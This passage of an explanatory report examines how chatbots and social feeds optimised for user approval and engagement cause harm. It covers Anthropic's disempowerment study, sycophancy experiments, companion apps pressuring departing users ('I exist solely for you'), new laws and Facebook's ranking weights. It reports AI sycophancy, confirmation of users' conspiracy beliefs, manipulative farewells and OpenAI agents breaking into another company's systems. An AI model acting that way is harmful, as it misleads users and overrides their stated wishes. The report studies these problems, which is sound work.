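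Some of the remaining users were very attached to GPT-4o. TechRadar described unhappy users and fresh anger at OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on people trying to recreate the model for themselves. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, although outside developers could still use GPT-4o through its API. The company had waited until nearly everyone had moved to another model, so the retirement did it far less harm than it would have in August 2025.

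OpenAI's newer safety reports emphasise emotional reliance and self-harm more. *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the default ChatGPT models released that August, has no section on sycophancy, so it is hard to tell whether the progress reported for GPT-5 has lasted.

The report does describe a decision that resembles the one about HH. OpenAI tests its models in long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad responses. The share of messages that broke the company's rules on self-harm rose from 3.3% for the previous default model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for paying users. OpenAI released the model anyway. It said that undesirable responses had not increased in its tests with real users and that it would investigate the discrepancy after launch.

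This decision was more defensible than the earlier one. The company counted bad responses in its live tests, whereas in April 2025 it had relied on whether people liked the model. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and GPT-5.6 Sol still did better on them than the default model of May 2026, which had broken the rules in 14.8% of messages. But dangerous conversations are rare, so a live test has to be very large to detect a change in how often they go wrong, and a test that finds no increase may have included too few of them.

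OpenAI has made some tests a condition of use, as it promised in 2025, though for a different kind of fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely inside the company. OpenAI introduced them after its agents broke into another company's systems in July. It is less clear whether OpenAI now takes staff warnings more seriously. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees raised security concerns months before the break-in, and that executives replied that testing had to move quickly to meet release dates.

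### How OpenAI now reviews distressing conversations

OpenAI now searches for the conversations that it missed in early 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the process for adults who have named a friend or relative to alert in a crisis:

1. Automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the chosen contact, and encourages the user to get in touch with that person directly.
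3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case, with the aim of doing so in under an hour.
4. If they agree that the danger is serious, the contact receives a short message without any of the chat's contents.

Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts. OpenAI has said that a separate team handles threats against other people, and can ban accounts and refer imminent dangers to the police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

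OpenAI also gives its models short summaries of safety concerns from earlier conversations, so that they can recognise a danger that builds up over time. When it tested these summaries in everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference for answers with or without them, so at least some fixes do not lower user ratings.

The system depends on a few people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covered a report that the alerts for parents had not worked as intended.

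Even if these alerts worked perfectly, they would catch only conversations that show signs of a crisis. They would miss, for example, a user who invests their savings in a weak business plan after ChatGPT calls it excellent.

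## Why users rate flattering and disempowering answers higher

Users preferred the flattering GPT-4o update in OpenAI's A/B test, but that test compared whole models and doesn't show how people rated individual conversations that harmed them. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer website for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, for potentially harmful ones. They ran the same search on conversations that users had rated, and those that could have misled users or taken over their decisions got more thumbs-up than average.

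### Three kinds of disempowerment potential

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered if their beliefs about their situation are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. A transcript rarely shows someone's values or what they did afterwards, so the study mostly measures disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation is the kind that could have one of these effects. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

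| Kind of potential | Example | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | A user with common symptoms suspects a rare disease, and the chatbot confirms it without caveats. | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgment distortion | A user asks who was right in a quarrel. The chatbot calls the partner "toxic", and the user accepts the verdict. | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | A user asks what to text a partner and sends the chatbot's message word for word. | 1 in 6,000 |

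For the last two kinds, a case counts as severe only if the user systematically hands over such judgments or decisions. Mild cases of each kind appeared in about 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations.

The conversations took place between December 12 and 19, 2025. A small AI model first discarded irrelevant ones, such as routine coding help, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential. The software also grouped similar cases and summarized each group, which let the researchers study patterns without reading private chats. To check the grading, they compared it with a person's judgments of 50 conversations. The grades matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. This agreement is decent, but because the sample was so small, the rates for rare, severe cases are still fairly rough.

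The risk depends heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user in some way, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Severe reality distortion was rare, but at the same rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 conversations involving it.

Claude caused reality distortion far more often by agreeing with something the user already believed than by inventing facts. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were stalking them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". The users took this as proof and came back with claims of a larger conspiracy.

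### Ratings register the harms that users notice

Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues could examine 563,612 of them from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of these. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than this, and the pattern held across topics.

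When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings depended on the type of harm. The share of thumbs-up fell well below the baseline when users seemed to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice or to have adopted value judgments that weren't theirs, but it stayed above the baseline when they had come to believe something false.

Harms, like errors, probably lower ratings only when users notice them. Someone who damages a relationship by sending a message Claude wrote, then returns to complain, knows that something went wrong, while someone Claude has convinced of a conspiracy theory thinks it helped them see the truth. One summary of cases like the second includes the phrase "thank you for saving the day Claude", and most of these users kept believing the conspiracy theories.

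Part of this contrast comes from how the study detected harm. The signs of a regrettable action often included the user saying they regretted it, while the signs of a false belief included remarks like "you've opened my eyes", so searching for the first will mostly find unhappy users and searching for the second will mostly find happy ones. The result for value judgments is the weakest, because the researchers had no confirmed example to test that classifier on and found no cases in the main sample.

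The comparison with the baseline has weaknesses too. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so a user may have been rating some other part of it. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't see how the same user would have rated an answer that pushed back. Timing may explain some of the gap. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from about 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, while conversations with disempowerment potential became more common. Those conversations were therefore more likely to come from months with high ratings, which could put their thumbs-up rate a few points above the average for the whole period even if users didn't like them better.

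### What a preference model rewards

Ratings do more damage if they shape training, and some developers train models directly on user feedback. Sharma and colleagues tested a more carefully designed reward signal, a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers generated 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. They then used best-of-*N* sampling, which takes *N* of the answers and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. A larger *N* gives the preference model more influence over the result, so the share of disempowering answers would rise with *N* if the model tended to score them higher than other answers, and fall if it scored them lower.

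The share barely changed. The preference model didn't favour disempowering answers as strongly as the thumbs data suggested, but it didn't make them less common either. Training with it would probably leave this behaviour about as common as before.

In one of the conversations, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten all day asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". In one answer, the chatbot orders the user to eat, take a short break, then work for 45 minutes. In another, it also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their situation best and asks which option sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first answer at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. If the scores work in the usual way, they correspond to a prediction that people would choose the first answer about 73% of the time.

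Sharma and colleagues count the orders as disempowering, but many people would find them more useful, and telling a hungry person to have lunch seems to do little harm. They acknowledge that their grader was noisy and sometimes graded identical advice differently only because one answer included a phrase like "but you know best". The test is therefore better evidence of how preference models treat bossy answers than of whether they reward harmful ones.

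### The rise during 2025

Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential remained below 10%.

The increase came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up over several months, so the new models can't fully explain it. Users also rated more conversations on personal topics, where the risk is higher, but the rate rose within those topics too, so this doesn't fully explain it either. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people giving feedback may also have changed. As models made fewer basic mistakes, users would have had less to complain about in technical work, and personal conversations would have made up a larger share of the feedback.

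Anthropic says sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. If so, changes in who uses Claude, what they ask and what they choose to rate probably account for much of the increase. The study can't separate these explanations.

Sharma and colleagues also found that mental health conversations made up a larger share of feedback in months when more of them had disempowerment potential, with a correlation of 0.92. This could mean users seek out disempowering answers. But both figures rose over the year, and two figures that rise together will correlate even if neither affects the other.

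### Experiments with flattering advice

Testing whether flattery itself earns higher ratings requires randomly assigning people to flattering and less flattering answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) reports three experiments that did this with 2,405 people.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what users have done. For one set of questions, they picked 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be at fault in all of these posts. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

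In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read either a reply that endorsed their behaviour or one that agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares the people who got sycophantic answers with those who didn't.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
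|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. OpenAI had relied on the same kinds of signal for GPT-4o. Making the reply sound warmer, or telling people it came from an AI, had no significant effect on how much it swayed their judgment. Changing a chatbot's tone or adding a label is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

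The live chats are the most realistic test but the hardest to interpret, because nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also compared agreement with criticism, so part of the difference may come from critical answers making people more apologetic.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, give some reason to suspect this. In an additional study of 1,099 people, they compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. After one conversation, the sycophantic version had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the two results don't contradict each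 other. But it remains unclear how much of the harm comes from flattery and how much of the difference comes from the good effects of criticism.

### Which parts of sycophancy people dislike

People can easily recognise sycophancy when they read someone else's conversation. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) showed participants chats with a bot that either flattered the user or challenged them. In one study of 291 people, readers gave the flattering bot an average sycophancy score of 4.09 out of 5, compared with 2.70 for the challenging bot.

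Readers' ratings separated sycophancy into three parts, each related differently to trust. Readers who saw more obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery or eagerness to please, trusted the bot less and were less interested in using it. Readers who thought the bot was more excited about the conversation trusted it more. Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust or interest in using the bot.

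Users object to gushing praise, as they did publicly with GPT-4o, so a company that corrects its chatbot by watching ratings will tone the praise down. But the ratings give the company little reason to fix a chatbot that calmly agrees with a bad decision, even though such agreement may do more harm than gushing.

Uncritical agreement is also harder to spot from inside a conversation, because a user sees only the answer to their own version of events, and that answer can look reasonable by itself. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 pairs of stories that described the same conflict from opposite sides. With no special instructions, the model told both sides that they weren't at fault in 25% of the pairs. When told to be strongly sycophantic, it did so in 63%.

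Users are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens, according to research cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Software has trouble detecting it too. Jiang, Li and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise answers in which a model had reversed its usual opinion to suit the user. Given one reversed answer and one ordinary answer, the best classifier ranked the reversed one as more suspicious about 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had made the task harder by forbidding the answering models from mentioning the user's preference.

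Even people who notice flattery don't always object. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 9.5% expressed serious concern, for example that it validated harmful thoughts, and about 10% were positive. Some users compared the sycophancy to established psychotherapy techniques. Only 1.3% said the flattery had made them trust the chatbot's feedback less.

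### Accurate assistants get lower ratings

Naveed and Fain also asked 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. One version put accuracy first and was told to disagree respectfully when it had reason to. Another had no special instructions, and the other two were sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions.

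| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction compared with the accuracy-first version (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% | – |
| No special instructions | 60% | 0.64 higher |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 0.47 higher |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 0.52 higher |

The accuracy-first version got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, and people trusted it less than the ordinary version. The other three versions didn't differ significantly from one another, so making the model more sycophantic didn't measurably improve its ratings, perhaps because the ordinary model was already agreeable enough. But making the ordinary model more independent, as a fix for sycophancy would, lowered satisfaction by more than half a point.

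Participants discussed matters of opinion and never saw the factual test, so they weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers over right ones. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked how the model did it. If the problem is tone, a company can make its chatbot more accurate without losing its users' approval, but if people dislike disagreement itself, any effective fix is likely to lower the ratings.

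Ibrahim and colleagues provide some evidence that people find agreement attractive in its own right. Their sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots had identical instructions about tone and style and differed only in how they treated the user's views. After short conversations with all three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

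The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks, some of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Users of the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than users of the neutral version did. But they became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with others as before. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the chatbot making people feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did.

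The effect is small, and satisfaction with human contact was an exploratory measure, so the finding needs replication. If the effect is real, a company would be unlikely to detect it from ratings, because users would rate the chatbot highly for the pleasant conversation while finding their friends slightly more disappointing.

### Whether users simply want to defer

One could object that calling these conversations harmful is paternalistic. Many users ask outright what to do, and Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their judgment to Claude, which goes along with it. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings may partly reflect a lasting human desire to defer, and say that deferring isn't disempowering in itself. Patients, for instance, usually do well to rely on their doctors.

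The objection is strong for ordinary decisions. A tired parent who asks how to handle a tantrum may want a clear instruction, and an answer that keeps asking what they think could be worse. Someone who has tried several chatbots and prefers the one that makes them feel understood has expressed a real preference, even if that chatbot's advice is no better.

The objection is much weaker for false beliefs. People who rely on someone else for facts normally want accurate ones, and Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people most often named truthfulness as a value they wanted from AI. The users who asked Claude whether they were "crazy" to suspect a conspiracy may have been happy to defer to it, but they were asking for an accurate judgment about the world, and Claude's agreement left them worse informed.

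## Companion chatbots that keep users from leaving

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. Replika and Chai, two of the better-known apps, have millions of active users. About half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their chatbot, according to earlier research by Harvard Business School's Julian De Freitas cited in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

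Some companion chatbots prolong conversations that users have decided to end. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that 37% of replies to users' goodbyes in five popular apps put emotional pressure on the user to stay. In experiments, such replies made conversations longer, but people didn't expect to enjoy the extra time any more than they would have after a plain goodbye.

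### How the apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 replies from each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye with a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two people classified each reply. Every conversation was new, so the chatbot had no history with the user.

| Kind of reply | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
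| Premature exit | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint | The chatbot describes grabbing the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 13% |
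| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user hadn't mentioned leaving. | 3% |

The shares add up to 107%, presumably because some replies belonged to more than one category.

The rate of manipulative replies was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.AI and 13.5% at Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on mental health and produced none. The 37% average excludes Flourish and would be 31% with it. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random from those shown on the screen, so those three rates partly depend on which characters the apps were promoting.

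Most users never see a reply that discourages them from leaving, because they close the app without saying goodbye. In a preliminary study of three companion apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving, and they did so more often after long conversations.

### How much longer people stayed

To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. The participants then chose and sent one of three farewell messages. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of the first five replies in the table. Participants could then leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

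Users who got the friendly goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. All five manipulative replies increased both numbers, from 42 seconds and 0.93 messages for emotional neglect to 98 seconds and 3.6 messages for fear of missing out. The paper describes this as an increase of up to 14 times, a ratio that is so large because few people wrote anything after a friendly goodbye. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added about 80 seconds to a 15-minute chat.

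Participants also rated their anger, guilt, curiosity and expected enjoyment right after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after a hint that they might miss something. Anger helped explain the extra messages after each of the five replies, but not the extra time, perhaps because angry people sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect, though guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

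A second experiment, which gives clearer evidence about enjoyment, compared the fear-of-missing-out reply with a friendly goodbye among 1,160 people who had chatted for either 5 or 15 minutes. The fear-of-missing-out reply prolonged the conversation about equally in both cases. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while the expectation that continuing would be fun stayed at about 57.

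The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person said again that they were leaving. About 43% answered politely, and one participant reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough". Others wrote things like "Are you threatening me?" All of these replies count as engagement when it is measured by the number of messages.

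The experiment has two weaknesses. Participants said goodbye because they were instructed to, so they may have been less keen to leave than someone who needs to sleep. The friendly goodbye also closed the conversation, whereas "I want to say one more thing" invites people to ask what it is, so some of the difference may come from giving them something to answer. A comparison with an ordinary friendly question would have helped separate that effect from the manipulation.

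### What a session-length figure leaves out

In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people to imagine using a companion app and showed them a farewell followed by either one of the same five replies or a neutral reply. They then rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to quit the app and to criticise it to others. The table shows their answers alongside the results of the 15-minute chats.

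| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit | Intention to criticise the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly or neutral goodbye | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Restraint | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 70 | 62 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 43 | 36 |

The first three manipulative replies made people significantly more inclined to quit and to complain. With restraint, agreement that the company deserved to be sued also rose from 17 to 37. Participants were stating intentions after reading a few lines, and they had no app to delete. But one participant in the earlier experiment posted Jessie's farewell on Reddit, where others called the chatbot clingy and possessive.

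Making a chatbot clingier can raise average session length even as total use falls, because people who quit have no more sessions to count. Suppose 100 people each have one 15-minute session a day. If a clingier chatbot adds 30 seconds to each session but drives ten people away, the average session rises from 15 to 15.5 minutes, while total use falls from 1,500 to 1,395 minutes a day. These numbers are invented, but De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion app companies boast of long sessions while losing many of their users over time.

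The gain in average session length would probably be too small to look suspicious. If a quarter of sessions end with a goodbye, 37% of those goodbyes get a manipulative reply, and each reply adds 40 seconds (roughly the average for the mix in the audit), the average session grows by less than four seconds. That is about 0.4% of a 15-minute chat, an increase that an ordinary product improvement could easily produce.

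A company that also tracked return visits might notice the damage from the needier replies. It would be less likely to notice a problem with replies that appeal to fear of missing out, which kept people longest and had no significant effect on their intention to quit or complain. People rated these replies as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but apparently didn't mind enough to leave. In the abstract of an April talk, De Freitas (2026) adds that people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. If so, a company that repeatedly tests replies and keeps whichever holds users longest will tend to end up with the ones users are least likely to recognise as manipulation.

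It is less certain how much these replies harm anyone. An extra minute of chat is a minor harm, and De Freitas's earlier research found that companions can reduce loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues didn't measure well-being, and they call for research on repeated exposure, teenagers and people who rely on a companion for emotional support. The replies can still be considered a fault because they work against what users have just said they want.

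### How the behaviour may have arisen

De Freitas and colleagues don't establish where the replies came from. They suggest that developers might have asked for the replies in the chatbot's instructions, or that the replies might have emerged from optimisation or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). They also leave open whether the designers knew how common the replies were.

Training could unintentionally make companion chatbots clingy. A reward signal based on conversation length would favour any reply that gets another message. Meta's experiment with hearts had the opposite effect, also unplanned, of making a chatbot say goodbye over and over. Companions could also have picked up clinginess from fiction and online conversations in which lovers beg each other to stay. A chatbot playing a possessive boyfriend might role-play grabbing a departing user's arm simply because it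 fits the character.

The audit's results can't distinguish between these explanations. The behaviour appeared after only four exchanges, so it doesn't require a long relationship. The paper cites Flourish's clean record as evidence that an app's purpose affects its behaviour, but Flourish may also differ in its model, characters and instructions. Its record does show that a companion app can avoid such replies. The paper's claim that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells is too strong, because the paper has no evidence of what the companies intended.

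If an instruction causes the behaviour, an engineer can delete it in minutes, but behaviour learned from a reward signal may return the next time the company trains on that signal. Either way, a company that judged the fix by session length would see a small loss.

### The FTC inquiry and the new laws

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. Fortune (2025) reported that the FTC sent letters to Alphabet, Meta, Snap, OpenAI, xAI and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. The letters asked what the companies had done to test their chatbots' safety, limit harm to young users and inform parents. The companies behind PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika and Chai were not among the reported recipients. It is not clear what the inquiry has found. In October 2026, *Scoop* reported that the FTC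 had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents (Curi, 2026).

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), approved in October 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) lists its main requirements. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI, have procedures to prevent harmful content about suicide or self-harm, and report to the state every year. Some duties don't begin until July 2027. People can sue under the law, according to National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026). None of the main requirements covers what a chatbot says when someone tries to leave.

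A 2026 Washington State law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete an account. The requirement applies when the company knows the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors, and individuals can sue, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* (2026) calls the law the first with prohibitions of this kind. Oregon has a similar rule against simulated distress when a minor wants to stop, which also applies when a company has reason to believe the user is a minor, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

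The farewell clause in Washington's law clearly covers the reply "I exist solely for you." It probably doesn't cover "I want to say one more thing," which expresses no distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment. The law's ban on discouraging minors from taking breaks might cover that reply. If it doesn't, lawmakers have mainly prohibited the replies that already put users off and left out the one that kept people longest. Neither state's farewell rule protects adults, and the experiments included only adults.

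China has taken a broader approach. A draft of its rules on human-like AI called for companion services to offer an easy way out, avoid trapping users by design, and prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The final measures took effect on July 15, 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*. They require companies to assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins.

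*When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) reports that most American bills on chatbot safety rely on disclosure. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that nearly all users already know they are talking to an AI, and that knowing doesn't change how they respond. The experiments support this, since participants knew Jessie was an AI and many were still polite to it.

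In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) thinks disclosure is sometimes appropriate but worries about a patchwork of state laws. Ambrose favors parental controls and narrow safeguards against documented harms over blanket bans. A rule on how chatbots respond to farewells could be one such safeguard, because regulators can test compliance by saying goodbye to a chatbot a few hundred times.

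Character.AI is in bankruptcy. In October 2026, a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). One $10 million offer would cover both the app and its records of users' messages (Brinsa, *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*).

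It isn't clear whether any of the five apps changed its farewells after the study. Karpas was still citing the original audit in August 2026. The audit's data come from before California's law took effect and before Washington and Oregon passed theirs, so they can't show whether the behaviour has since declined.

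## Facebook and YouTube: engagement figures against internal findings of harm

Facebook and YouTube have tested some changes to their feeds for months or years, whereas the farewell experiments with companion chatbots followed people for minutes. Leaked files and lawsuits have exposed part of what the companies' staff found. Removing clickbait and needless notifications reduced use at first but increased it later. Facebook delayed, weakened or held back several changes meant to reduce angry, false or divisive posts, partly to protect engagement, though at least one of them turned out not to lower it.

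### How Facebook scored a "meaningful" interaction

Facebook's News Feed chooses and orders the posts each user sees. Machine-learning models predict how likely the user is to like, share or comment on each post, and the posts with the highest combined scores appear first. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had found to be worse for well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

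*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Hagey and Horwitz, describes internal documents that reveal a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. Facebook responded with a metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which gave points for users' interactions with a post.

| User's action | Points |
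|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

The core of a feed's ranking formula is typically a weighted sum of predicted actions, according to Cunningham and colleagues:

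$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \times P(\text{user takes action } k)$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight on action *k*. The real formula has hundreds more terms, but using the points above as weights shows what the scheme rewards.

| Post (all probabilities invented) | Like | Reaction | Significant comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.45 |
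| Divisive political post | 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.85 |

The photo is four times as likely as the political post to get a like, but the political post ranks higher because of its comments, which count for the same number of points whether they are furious or kind.

Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, which the company cared about more.

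The evidence on what users thought is mixed. Facebook's data scientists surveyed people repeatedly that summer, and many said their feeds had got worse. Cunningham and colleagues cite another internal test from 2018 in which 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction with the new ranking than without it. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a holdout group that had gone six months without it.

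The damage was easier to see among people who write posts professionally. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the feed was rewarding divisive material. He cited a BuzzFeed post about things "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race. In Poland, one political party's social media team estimated that the change to the feed had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Peretti had a business interest in complaining, and the party had a reason to blame Facebook for its own negativity, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

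### Angry reactions and long chains of reshares

Facebook began to reward strong feelings in 2017, a year before the MSI change, when its feed started counting each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*). A staff member warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on false, toxic and low-quality posts.

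Facebook users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even though each angry reaction counted as much as four or five likes, angry reactions added only about 3% as many points as likes did. They mattered because they were concentrated on particular posts, which the feed then showed to more people.

Some of those clicks were complaints. Zuckerberg once told a user in a public reply that people could use the angry reaction to signal dislike, but this made Facebook show similar posts more often.

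Facebook took three years to correct the weight:

| Date | Value of an angry reaction |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 likes |
| 2018 | 4 likes |
| 2019 | Staff propose cutting it to 1 or 0, and the company drops the plan |
| 2020 | 1.5 likes |
| September 2020 | 0 |

Engagement wasn't the only reason for the delay. Some employees argued that anger is a basic human emotion and that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on it, and the company was reluctant to treat one emotion as worth less than another. It changed its mind partly because research showed that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts.

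After Facebook set the weight to zero, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence but were just as active. Facebook could have made this change years earlier with no apparent downside.

Researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common in reshared posts. Facebook's feed used a prediction called "downstream MSI" to boost posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on. In tests, weakening this boost for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

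Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other kinds of post. In a memo on the meeting, Stepanov wrote that Zuckerberg was open to a test, but added, "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Whether Facebook launched the fix would therefore depend on the metric that had helped to spread the posts. If the boost worked by promoting posts that provoke comments, removing it would almost certainly lower MSI.

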